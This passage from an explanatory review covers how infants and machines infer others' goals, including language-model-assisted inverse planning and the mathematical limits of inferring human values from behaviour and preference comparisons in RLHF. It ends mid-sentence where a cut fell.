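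Gaze following develops early, but it need not be innate. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that infants' accuracy differed between horizontal and vertical gaze, as predicted from a robot that learned the skill. Theories based on an understanding of shared attention do not predict this difference. The paper concludes that a simple learning mechanism may be enough if the infant's surroundings provide suitably structured experience.

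Ullman and colleagues also suggest testing their account of hands by repeatedly showing infants a mechanical device that moves objects. If the account is right, the infants should come to expect of the device what they expect of hands. This result would support the proposed route from mover events to expectations about agents, but it would not show that the route leads to an expectation of efficiency. Their program learns where hands are and where people look, but it does not predict what anyone will do.

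### Telling a network which actors are animate

Shimon Ullman later studied prediction with Shify Treger. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025), they trained networks on a version of Woodward's test made from simple icons. An actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. Animate actors, such as people and animals, go to the same object in its new place, while inanimate ones, such as books and suitcases, repeat their earlier movement.

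The researchers compared two otherwise identical networks. One received a description such as "cake, bag, girl", while the other received "cake, bag, animate girl". The word "animate" was an arbitrary marker, and the network had to learn from examples what it implied. Both were then tested on actors from the training data with new objects. The labelled network reached perfect accuracy with 320 training examples, while the unlabelled one reached about 80% with 320 and about 87% with 1,280.

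The advantage is unsurprising, because the label separates the two rules the network has to learn. Without it, the network must also learn which actors follow which rule. The label may make the task too easy. If the objects always swap, as they do in the paper's example, a network can succeed by learning that animate actors change sides and inanimate ones do not, without representing the object as something the actor wants.

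Further experiments tested actors that were new to the networks. Each sequence showed the actor's earlier choice before introducing two new objects, so an observer could infer from that choice which rule the actor followed. The networks first trained on 640 examples with familiar actors, then trained further on the harder task. The labelled network reached perfect accuracy on new actors after a few passes through the data, while the unlabelled network reached 65%. When the researchers also flipped the layout, moving objects from the top to the bottom, the labelled network came close to perfect accuracy and the unlabelled network reached about 63%.

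The labelled network still had help with the new actors, because the researchers labelled which ones were animate. The unlabelled network's failure is more informative, because it was shown each new actor's behaviour once but made little use of that information. But Treger and Ullman did not search extensively for the best training settings, so a better-tuned network might have done better.

They then had the network learn the label instead of receiving it. Two extra frames showed whether the actor moved by itself, a cue that infants also use. The network learned to classify actors perfectly from 320 examples, and its classification could serve as the label in the prediction task, which used 640 examples. A network that received all the frames at once and learned only to predict the final movement reached about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest dataset.

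This is better evidence that learning simple concepts first helps, because the network learned animacy from data. But people chose animacy as the concept to learn and supplied the correct answers for that stage of training. Engineers who take this approach build in the order of learning and let the network learn the content. An infant's visual system, or something about what infants see, would have to provide a similar order without a teacher.

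The researchers also gave the network an actor's goal directly, in descriptions such as "girl with goal cake". This network soon reached perfect accuracy, even with new actors and goals, while a network without the goal reached about 82%. The result is weak evidence that a concept of goals helps with *inferring* goals, because the description already names the object the actor will choose.

### Large models on the same task

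In an updated version of the paper, Treger and Ullman gave a similar test to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, some from early 2026. Each adult watched one short video and chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. The animate actors entered the scene by themselves, while a pendulum pushed the inanimate ones. The models saw up to ten frames of each video. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

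| | Animate actors | Inanimate actors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

On average, the models told animate actors from inanimate ones 98% of the time, but Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them fail to use this knowledge when they predict behaviour. They write that six of the eight models scored between 35% and 53% on animate actors, though their table shows only five in that range. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not differ significantly from people.

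The conclusion also looks too strong for the better models. In 63% of the animate videos, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly predicted that the actor would return to its old side, but it made that prediction in 94% of the inanimate ones. Its predictions therefore changed in the right direction, although it relied too much on the old path. The same is true of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, but not of the other four models. The pendulum complicates this reading, because a model's predictions might depend on it and not on whether the actor is animate.

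Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as people on both kinds of video, without any training designed for this task. This supports the scaling view, since it shows that a large model can pass without separate training in animacy. Teaching early concepts first may still reduce the amount of data a model needs. Treger and Ullman point out that advanced models train on up to trillions of words and billions of captioned images, far more than an infant gets. They propose training the visual part of such models on early concepts, but have not yet tested whether this helps.

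### Letting a language model describe the situation

Inverse planners need little data, but someone has to describe each situation for them. Language models are trained on text about restaurants, kitchens and locked doors, so several groups have used them to supply these descriptions.

In LLM-augmented inverse planning (LAIP), Gelpí and colleagues ask a language model to list preferences the agent might have, then judge how likely each preference would make each available action. LAIP then uses Bayes' rule to turn these judgements into a probability for each preference.

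LAIP's main test involves three restaurants. An agent passes up the chance to go elsewhere and walks to a room from which it can see the Japanese restaurant. The restaurant is closed, so the agent turns back and eats Chinese food. An observer should infer that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this ranking, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2%, or 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods led to more confidence that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating.

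Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten paths and compared their answers with those of an ideal observer, which assumed the agent would almost always take the most efficient route to its preferred restaurant. With GPT-4o, LAIP's answers correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.94. LAIP's answers correlated significantly with the observer's for all seven models, while answers from the ordinary prompts never did.

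They also removed the exact calculation and asked the language model to apply Bayes' rule itself. This made no measurable difference for GPT-4o but hurt some smaller models badly. For GPT-4o, most of the benefit seems to come from considering each possible preference separately, since the model could do the arithmetic.

LAIP also did well on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment. It answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The improvement was much smaller when the person being observed had a false belief, with LAIP scoring 46.6% and GPT-4 alone 42.7%.

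LAIP's designers still decide that the observer should reason about preferences. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the program choose which mental states to include. The program starts with as few as possible. If its answer remains uncertain, it can add others, such as goals or beliefs, or look further back in time. Each addition has to reduce uncertainty enough to outweigh a small penalty for complexity.

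In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The program estimates whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya might have seen and what she might believe, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. The program then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she believes are damaged, so her choice to use them is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

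Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. The gain was largest on MMToM-QA (from 44.0% to 75.5%), which has very long descriptions, and smallest on BigToM (from 82.4% to 86.9%), which includes Kavya's story. When people specified the mental states by hand, the average rose only slightly, to 82.7%, so the language model could choose what to model nearly as well as a researcher. Looking only at the latest step lowered accuracy a lot. Always including every step also lowered it, apparently because irrelevant events interfered.

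AutoToM's stopping rule is based on confidence rather than accuracy, so the program may stop at a wrong answer if the language model misestimates how likely an action is. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes evaluates similar hypotheses incorrectly and sometimes leaves out a relevant mental state.

### Writing the planner's world

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the traditional planner. In its system, LIRAS, a language model reads the instructions for a task and writes the rules of the task's world in PDDL, the language Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The language model also lists the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs, and converts each picture into a description the planner can use. A conventional inverse planner, with the Boltzmann rule built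 in, then does the reasoning.

The researchers compared LIRAS's answers with people's judgements in three settings. In one, a student chooses between food trucks that may be out of sight. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way. In the third, a player collects keys to reach a gem behind locked doors, under rules that change between versions. The table gives the correlation between each system's answers and people's. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model. The "no planner" column shows a version in which the same model wrote the description of the world and then answered the questions itself.

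| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | No planner | o3 alone | Full LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Keys, standard rules | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Keys, two per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
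| Keys, reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Keys, different colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Keys, two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The gap between the last column and the "no planner" column shows that this language model needed the planner. Without it, the model could not infer what the agent probably wanted, even with a written description of the world. On the key tasks, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

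In one maze, the player passes some nearby keys and heads for one further away. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that the player wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the distant key could also open both doors on the way to gem A, so A becomes about as likely as B. People and LIRAS changed their judgements accordingly when a sentence changed the inference in this way, but language models used on their own either kept favouring B or started to.

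LIRAS also had help with perception, since the researchers had the language model examine each picture one grid square at a time. They listed the agent's possible actions in the instructions and had the model try again whenever its program failed to run. They acknowledge that the method is limited to simple grids and depends on clearly stated rules. The tasks suit a planner, since several come from earlier experiments in which hand-built planners matched people's judgements.

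### How much is still built in?

LIRAS separates theory of mind from general knowledge, much as Chandra and colleagues would. People build in the assumption that agents choose efficiently and keep their beliefs consistent with what they see, while the language model supplies what it has learned about the situation. This combines the scaling view that nobody can write down everything about restaurants and doors with the core-knowledge view that a general principle about agents is worth stating explicitly.

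LAIP and AutoToM have less built in by people. The language model also estimates how likely each action would be, so any expectation of efficiency comes from its training. People supply the method of reasoning backwards from actions to mental states and, in AutoToM, a list of the kinds of mental state to consider. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) divides the work similarly for a robot that helps a person build something. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, then scores how well each prediction fits the person's actions.

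LAIP's close agreement with its ideal observer supports the scaling view as well as inverse planning, because GPT-4o's judgements about actions nearly reproduced the results of a model that assumes efficient routes, although nobody had given GPT-4o that assumption. But these judgements will also include any mistakes GPT-4o has learned, such as its tendency to overestimate how rationally people gamble. Bayes' rule cannot correct those mistakes, because it takes the judgements as given. LIRAS has a related problem, since its fixed choice rule will produce wrong inferences about people who regularly depart from it.

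None of these systems explains how a learner could acquire the assumption of efficiency from something simpler. Chandra and colleagues suggest that if a theory of mind is a programming language, children could develop by changing the language itself, for example by adding a way to express false beliefs. In LIRAS, the language model can write new programs about agents, but it cannot revise the assumption that they choose efficiently.

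### Do reasoning models still need the planner?

The evidence is thin because neither Gelpí and colleagues nor the February 2025 version of *AutoToM* included a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Both report large gains over models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but those gains may not apply to later models.

Ying and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. LIRAS had a clear advantage on three of the nine measures, the two about food trucks and the one about the astronaut's rewards. On the other six, the margins of error overlapped, and o3's correlation was slightly higher on three of those. So a reasoning model without a planner could already match a small model that had one on many of these tasks, though less consistently, and much stronger models have appeared since.

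It is also unclear why o3 did worse in some cases. It might have misread the pictures, which it had to interpret without the square-by-square procedure, or it might have reasoned badly about the agent. Researchers could test this by giving a current reasoning model the same description that LIRAS gives its planner, then comparing how closely the model's and the planner's answers match people's. If they matched equally well, the model would no longer need a separate planner for these tasks. The planner could still be useful, because people can inspect and correct the goals and costs it considered.

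## What does each view predict for machines that infer human values?

Many combinations of what people want and how they choose could produce the same behaviour, so a machine that infers values needs an assumption about how people choose. The core-knowledge view predicts that a learner with a built-in model of agents will need to see less behaviour and cope better with new situations, but will go wrong where people make systematic mistakes. The scaling view predicts that a learner trained on broad enough data will learn to recognise those mistakes, but will be unreliable where data are sparse or in new situations.

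### One commuter, several possible values

Suppose a woman can walk to work by a short route that costs 4 units of effort or a long route that costs 8, and she takes the long one on nine days out of ten. The machine has to infer r, the extra value she gets from the long route, perhaps because it follows a river. If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with β setting how strongly she favours better options, the odds are

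P(long) / P(short) = exp(β(r − 8)) / exp(−4β) = exp(β(r − 4))

The observed odds are 9 to 1, so β(r − 4) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This equation has two unknowns, so each assumption about β gives a different value of r.

| Assumption | r | Net benefit of the long route (r − 4) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| β = −1 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| She doesn't know the short route exists | possibly 0 | −4 |

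A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. This is an odd account of a walk to work, but a less odd one of someone who keeps buying cigarettes while trying to quit. In the last row, her choices reveal nothing about how she compares the routes, because she isn't comparing them. (On the tenth day, she might have been chatting to a colleague and not noticed which way they went.)

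A machine that is supposed to help her should leave her on the long route under the first two assumptions and show her the short one under the other two.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The calculation assumes the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer without knowing how a person chooses. They describe a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

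Even then, every possible reward function fits, because any of them can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour the machine observed. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. This ambiguity also means that whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

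A planner that ignores rewards looks like a cheat, and scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They found three absurd explanations that are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does by reflex.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
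- At every moment, she does exactly what she least wants to do.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A correct explanation must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these.

The true explanation also has a mirror image, in which the sign of everything the person values is reversed and the planner seeks what it used to avoid. This version produces the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. The rows for β = 1 and β = −1 are an example, with net benefits of 2.2 and −2.2.

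Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need many such details. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

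This last step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. But the main conclusion doesn't need the conjecture. In any such language, the mirror image is about as short as the truth, so a machine can't use simplicity to determine whether a person loves something or hates it.

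### What more observation can fix

Observing more behaviour does help a machine whose model has the right form. Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the short route from 4 to 6. The commuter should then take the long route on about 99% of days if β is 1 and r is 6.2, 96% if β is 0.5 and r is 8.4, and 55% if β is −1 and r is 1.8. The machine can work out both β and r by watching how she responds to changes in cost.

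This works only if the machine knows the costs and is right that nothing else affects her choice. Suppose she also has a habit of taking the long route, which adds a fixed amount h to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds) = β(r − extra cost) + h

Changing the extra cost still reveals β, because β determines how sharply she responds to the change. But r and h appear only in the sum βr + h. If β is 1, a woman who values the long route at 6.2 and has no habit will take it exactly as often as a woman who values it at 0 and has a habit of 6.2, whatever the routes cost. Even years of observing their choices would not show which woman enjoys the route and which takes it out of habit.

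*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more general version of this for choices between pairs of options. Any set of values, with any level of attention to those values, can fit the choices if the person's assumed default tendencies are adjusted to match. The paper concludes that a Bayesian prior, a larger neural network or more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem alone. Observing the two women after a move to another city might help tell them apart, since a taste for rivers should survive the move and a habit of taking one particular street should not. But the machine can use that evidence only if it assumes something about how habits work.

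Economists have the same problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that people's behaviour does not determine their rewards, their beliefs and how much they discount the future all at once. A machine that wrongly assumes the commuter knows about both routes can fit her behaviour perfectly and still get her values wrong. Given her values, it could instead infer her beliefs, as researchers can when they assume that a server in a game cares only about winning it. The paper adds that some predictions about behaviour under changed conditions hold whichever explanation is true. A machine that needs only those predictions doesn't have to identify the person's values.

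This limits what scale can achieve with records of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes perfect prediction, so a network trained on enough walks to predict everything the commuter will do would still need some way to infer what she wants.

### Can language and shared biology supply the rest?

A defender of learning from data can reply that machines can learn from more than records of movement. People also say what they want and explain one another's choices, and their shared biology makes many of their wants alike. Armstrong and Mindermann accept part of this, noting that people constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and that these judgments often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these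 *normative assumptions*.

Asking is often the quickest way to get the missing information. If the commuter says she has never heard of the short route, the machine has no reason to think that r is 6.2. Formally, her answer is more behaviour, and the proof covers it too, because a strange enough planner could make her say anything. But it is much safer to assume that people usually tell the truth about which streets they know than to assume that they choose routes well.

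Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook some of their own biases. A machine that infers values from stated preferences must therefore assume something about how accurately people report what they want.

When the value of an AI response to people varies around an average, choices between pairs of responses can't determine both the average and the spread, because multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding two absolute judgments is enough to determine them. For instance, suppose a response scores above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation must both be 1. This works only if the values follow the assumed distribution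 and people report them accurately.

The mirror-image problem also has a modest remedy, which is to assume that most people are right more often than they are wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns from several experts and gives each a trust score, with negative scores for those who systematically prefer the worse option. The experts' comparisons can't show whether everyone is reliable or everyone systematically prefers the worse option. The system gets the right answer if most experts are reliable and training starts from a suitable point.

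Language models may learn many such assumptions, correct or not, from text. Liu, Geng and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4o shared people's tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

Shared biology helps a human observer more directly, because she can use her own mind as a model of someone else's. If infants are born expecting agents to act efficiently, that expectation may be one of the shared assumptions. A machine has no human biology, so it has to get equivalent assumptions from its designers or from data people produce. It also can't simply treat human biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann objected that this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

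Another possibility is to examine how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet with a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and guess from his confidence that he has those cards. If Alice were a computer program, an inspector could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, the inspector would have to interpret her brain activity, which requires further assumptions.

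The reply is right that engineers need not write all the assumptions by hand. But it relies on people's reports and judgments, or on knowledge of their brains, and needs assumptions about how much to trust each source. It doesn't show that a machine could infer values from behaviour and a general preference for simple explanations alone.

### How much harm can a slightly wrong assumption do?

No model of human choice, whether built in or learned, will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour.

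In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a model in which people always choose one of the best options is not robust to any error. For the commuter, this model would imply that r is exactly 4, because the two routes are equally good only at that value.

The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes much better. It correctly identifies the best action in each situation, despite almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person takes that action more often than any other. The commuter who has never heard of the short route doesn't meet this condition, and neither does anyone whose habits usually lead them to a worse action.

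If the machine needs to rank all possible ways of behaving, rather than just find the best one, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β, which must still be positive. In the commuter example, the machine correctly ranks the long route first whether it assumes a β of 1 or 0.5. But this guarantee covers only the setting in which the machine observed the commuter. If a closed bridge then raises the cost of the long route from 8 to 12, she should prefer that route only if r is above 8. A machine that inferred an r of 6.2 would send her the short way, while one that inferred 8.4 would keep her on the long route.

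These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. Very small errors in the model can lead to large errors on this scale.

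One such error concerns patience. Suppose the machine assumes that the commuter values a reward one step later at 90% of the same reward now. Any reward function can be altered by adding 90 for entering a park and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later. At 90%, the later loss counts as 90 and the changes cancel, so the machine can't tell from her behaviour whether the original function or the altered one is right. But if she really values later rewards at 95%, the loss counts as 95, and the altered function makes visiting the park worse by 5. Multiplying both changes by 100 makes it worse by 500. The error in the inferred values can therefore be large no matter how close the assumed figure is to the true one.

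An error about what the person's actions do has a similar effect. On a slippery grid, an attempt to move right might be equally likely to end to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. These two reward functions are indistinguishable on the slippery grid, but on a grid where every move goes as intended, the first rewards moving right and the second punishes it. Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch of this kind, however slight, can produce a large error under all the standard models.

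They also prove that small errors in describing behaviour can reverse the inferred values. With β at 1, someone who gains 0.02 from the long route takes it 50.5% of the time, while someone who loses 0.02 takes it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other. This example is less alarming than the others, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little when the machine gets her preference wrong. Requiring reward functions to be large doesn't remove the problem, because large amounts can cancel out, as they did in the park, leaving only a small part that affects behaviour.

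Even a correct model of human behaviour does not guarantee that the inferred values will work in a new setting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that under the Boltzmann model, little ambiguity remains if the machine uses the inferred values where it learned them. If the effects of actions or the person's patience change, the same values may lead the machine to the wrong behaviour. Skalse and Abate add that designers can reduce errors by using findings from psychology, and that machines can learn models of behaviour from data, but that neither method will realistically remove every error.

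These theorems concern the worst case, so they show that small errors can be disastrous but not how often this happens. A single pair of reward functions that the machine confuses is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if nobody has such values. Few people, for example, are likely to value entering a park at 9,000 and leaving it at −10,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, but the designer would have to be sure not to exclude the person's real values. The theorems also assume unlimited data.

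### What each view expects

The predictions below apply two general positions to value learners. The last column separates what proponents wrote from what only follows from their position.

| View | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Core knowledge | A built-in model needs less behaviour | Lake and colleagues claim this for learning in general |
| Core knowledge | It generalises to new situations | Lake and colleagues argue this for judging agents in stories |
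| Core knowledge | It fails where people are systematically irrational | Inference |
| Scaling | A learned model captures real biases, given broad data | Inference |
| Scaling | It fails where data are thin or behaviour is new | Inference, though Botvinick and colleagues call learning from limited data a key challenge |

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows why a built-in model should need less behavioural data. In it, a machine watches someone who is still learning to act well. If the machine assumes only that her choices will approach the best ones in the long run, it can generally infer only her preferred action in each situation. If it assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, her mistakes are informative too, because she should make serious ones less often. The machine can then estimate how much she values every option, with an error bound that depends on how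 often she visits each situation. The paper notes, however, that nobody could follow the rule perfectly without knowing exactly what every action is worth.

Suppose a new tunnel cuts the cost of the commuter's short route from 4 to 1, and she knows about it. The long route now costs 7 more than the short one. A planner with β fixed at 1, which has inferred that r is 6.2, predicts that she will take the long route on only 31% of days, even though it has no data on how anyone responds to a tunnel. This prediction should be good if she chooses between the routes as the planner assumes.

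But suppose she walks by habit and still takes the long route on 90% of days. The planner can fit this only by raising r to 9.2, because it treats each day she ignores the tunnel as further evidence that she loves the river. Systematic irrationality should cause this kind of failure in a built-in model. A designer could add habits to the planner, but would first have to know about them and decide how strong they are.

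A network trained on thousands of commuters might have learned that most people keep to their usual route for months after a better one opens. It would then predict her behaviour much better than the planner would. If its training data included no new routes, it would have to extrapolate, and its training would not guarantee a sensible answer. Even if the network correctly predicted that she would ignore the tunnel, it could not infer from this whether she would be glad of a reminder. It would need evidence of what people valued, such as reports of whether they regretted their habits.

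The first prediction concerns how much of a particular person's behaviour the machine must see. A large pretrained model might need as few observations of the commuter as the planner does, because it has learned from text how people talk about walks, rivers and habits. If both inferred her values correctly from ten days of walking, the result would show that the assumption can be built in or learned from data, not that the pretrained model had worked without one.

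## What happens when value learners assume rationality, and when they learn how people behave?

Developers already train value learners on a large scale, and most of these learners assume a simple form of rationality. In experiments, this assumption can make a learner badly wrong about what people want when those people make systematic mistakes. Learning how people behave can help, but in the studies that tested this, the learner also needed some information about what people wanted.

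### The choice rule behind preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry rule:

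P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of answers i and j. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β set to 1. If the scores are equal, people should choose each answer half the time. If answer i scores 1 point more, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 points more, 90%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices people made. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF, changes how the language model learns from the comparisons but still assumes this link between choices and scores.

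The rule builds in much less than an inverse planner, since it doesn't model beliefs, routes or costs. It assumes that every answer has a single score, that people make fewer mistakes when the gap between scores is larger, and that everyone is equally reliable on every comparison. The data determine what earns a high score, which could be accuracy, politeness or length. Current practice therefore combines a very small rational-agent prior with a lot of learning.

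Even these few assumptions can fail. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. People also differ in their preferences, and a learner can't identify the mix of preferences in a group from choices between pairs. It needs rankings of at least three answers.

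*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that inattention can cause errors even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is slightly better than B and C, but only careful readers notice, so people choose A over each of them just 51% of the time. B is obviously better than C and wins 99% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training ranks options as a Borda count does, which here means by their overall share of wins. If people see each pair equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 74%. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that people will choose B over A about 67% of the time, although they actually chose A 51% of the time.

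### Mistakes that β can't absorb

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the choices are wrong. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

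For thousands of such questions, the researchers paired the correct answer with one that reflected a known bias. They then simulated evaluators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these choices with a fixed β answered about 1.7% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training. Changing β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made no real difference. This makes sense because, with any positive β, the answer that evaluators choose more often gets the higher score.

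Horter and colleagues' own method sets β separately for each comparison. Another language model estimates how likely the choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and choices that are likely to be biased get a β close to 0, so they have little influence on the scores. With the same biased choices, this method produced correct answers 67.6% of the time.

The method's success depends on how well its judge recognises biases. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. The method therefore still needs an assumption about human error, which is now built into the judge. These questions had known correct answers. If people were instead choosing between two poems, the judge would have to decide which of their tastes to discount, and Horter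 and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Reducing the weight of biased choices also throws away information. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used proofs and simulations to show that if a learner knows the bias, it can use those choices and may even learn more from them than from perfectly rational ones.

If a commuter choosing between two routes is a perfect planner, she takes the long route every day when its extra value, r, is above 4, so her behaviour is the same whether r is 4.1 or 40. If she instead follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, she takes the long route on 52% of days when r is 4.1 and on 90% when r is 6.2, so an observer can estimate r from how often she mistakenly takes the short route. Chan and colleagues proved that in some situations an observer can fully determine a person's reward function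 from Boltzmann behaviour but can learn nothing about it from perfectly rational behaviour.

They also simulated people with other biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, an observer who knew the bias could usually learn more from people with some degree of it than from perfectly rational people. The one exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

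In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever one they had, so the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.25, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the typical probability for the true reward function rose to 0.50.

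However, the observer benefits only if it has the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An observer who assumes that she considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

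But the model did not have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

### How errors in the model carry over

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how errors in a model of people affect the rewards a learner infers. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, the average extra surprise from predicting with the model instead of the person's true probabilities.

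In their worst case, the learner gets a person's rewards badly wrong even though its model of that person's behaviour is off by an arbitrarily small amount. They could construct such a person for any set of observations of continuous actions, such as steering. However, they did this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner had observed, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

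Under further assumptions, they proved a reassuring bound:

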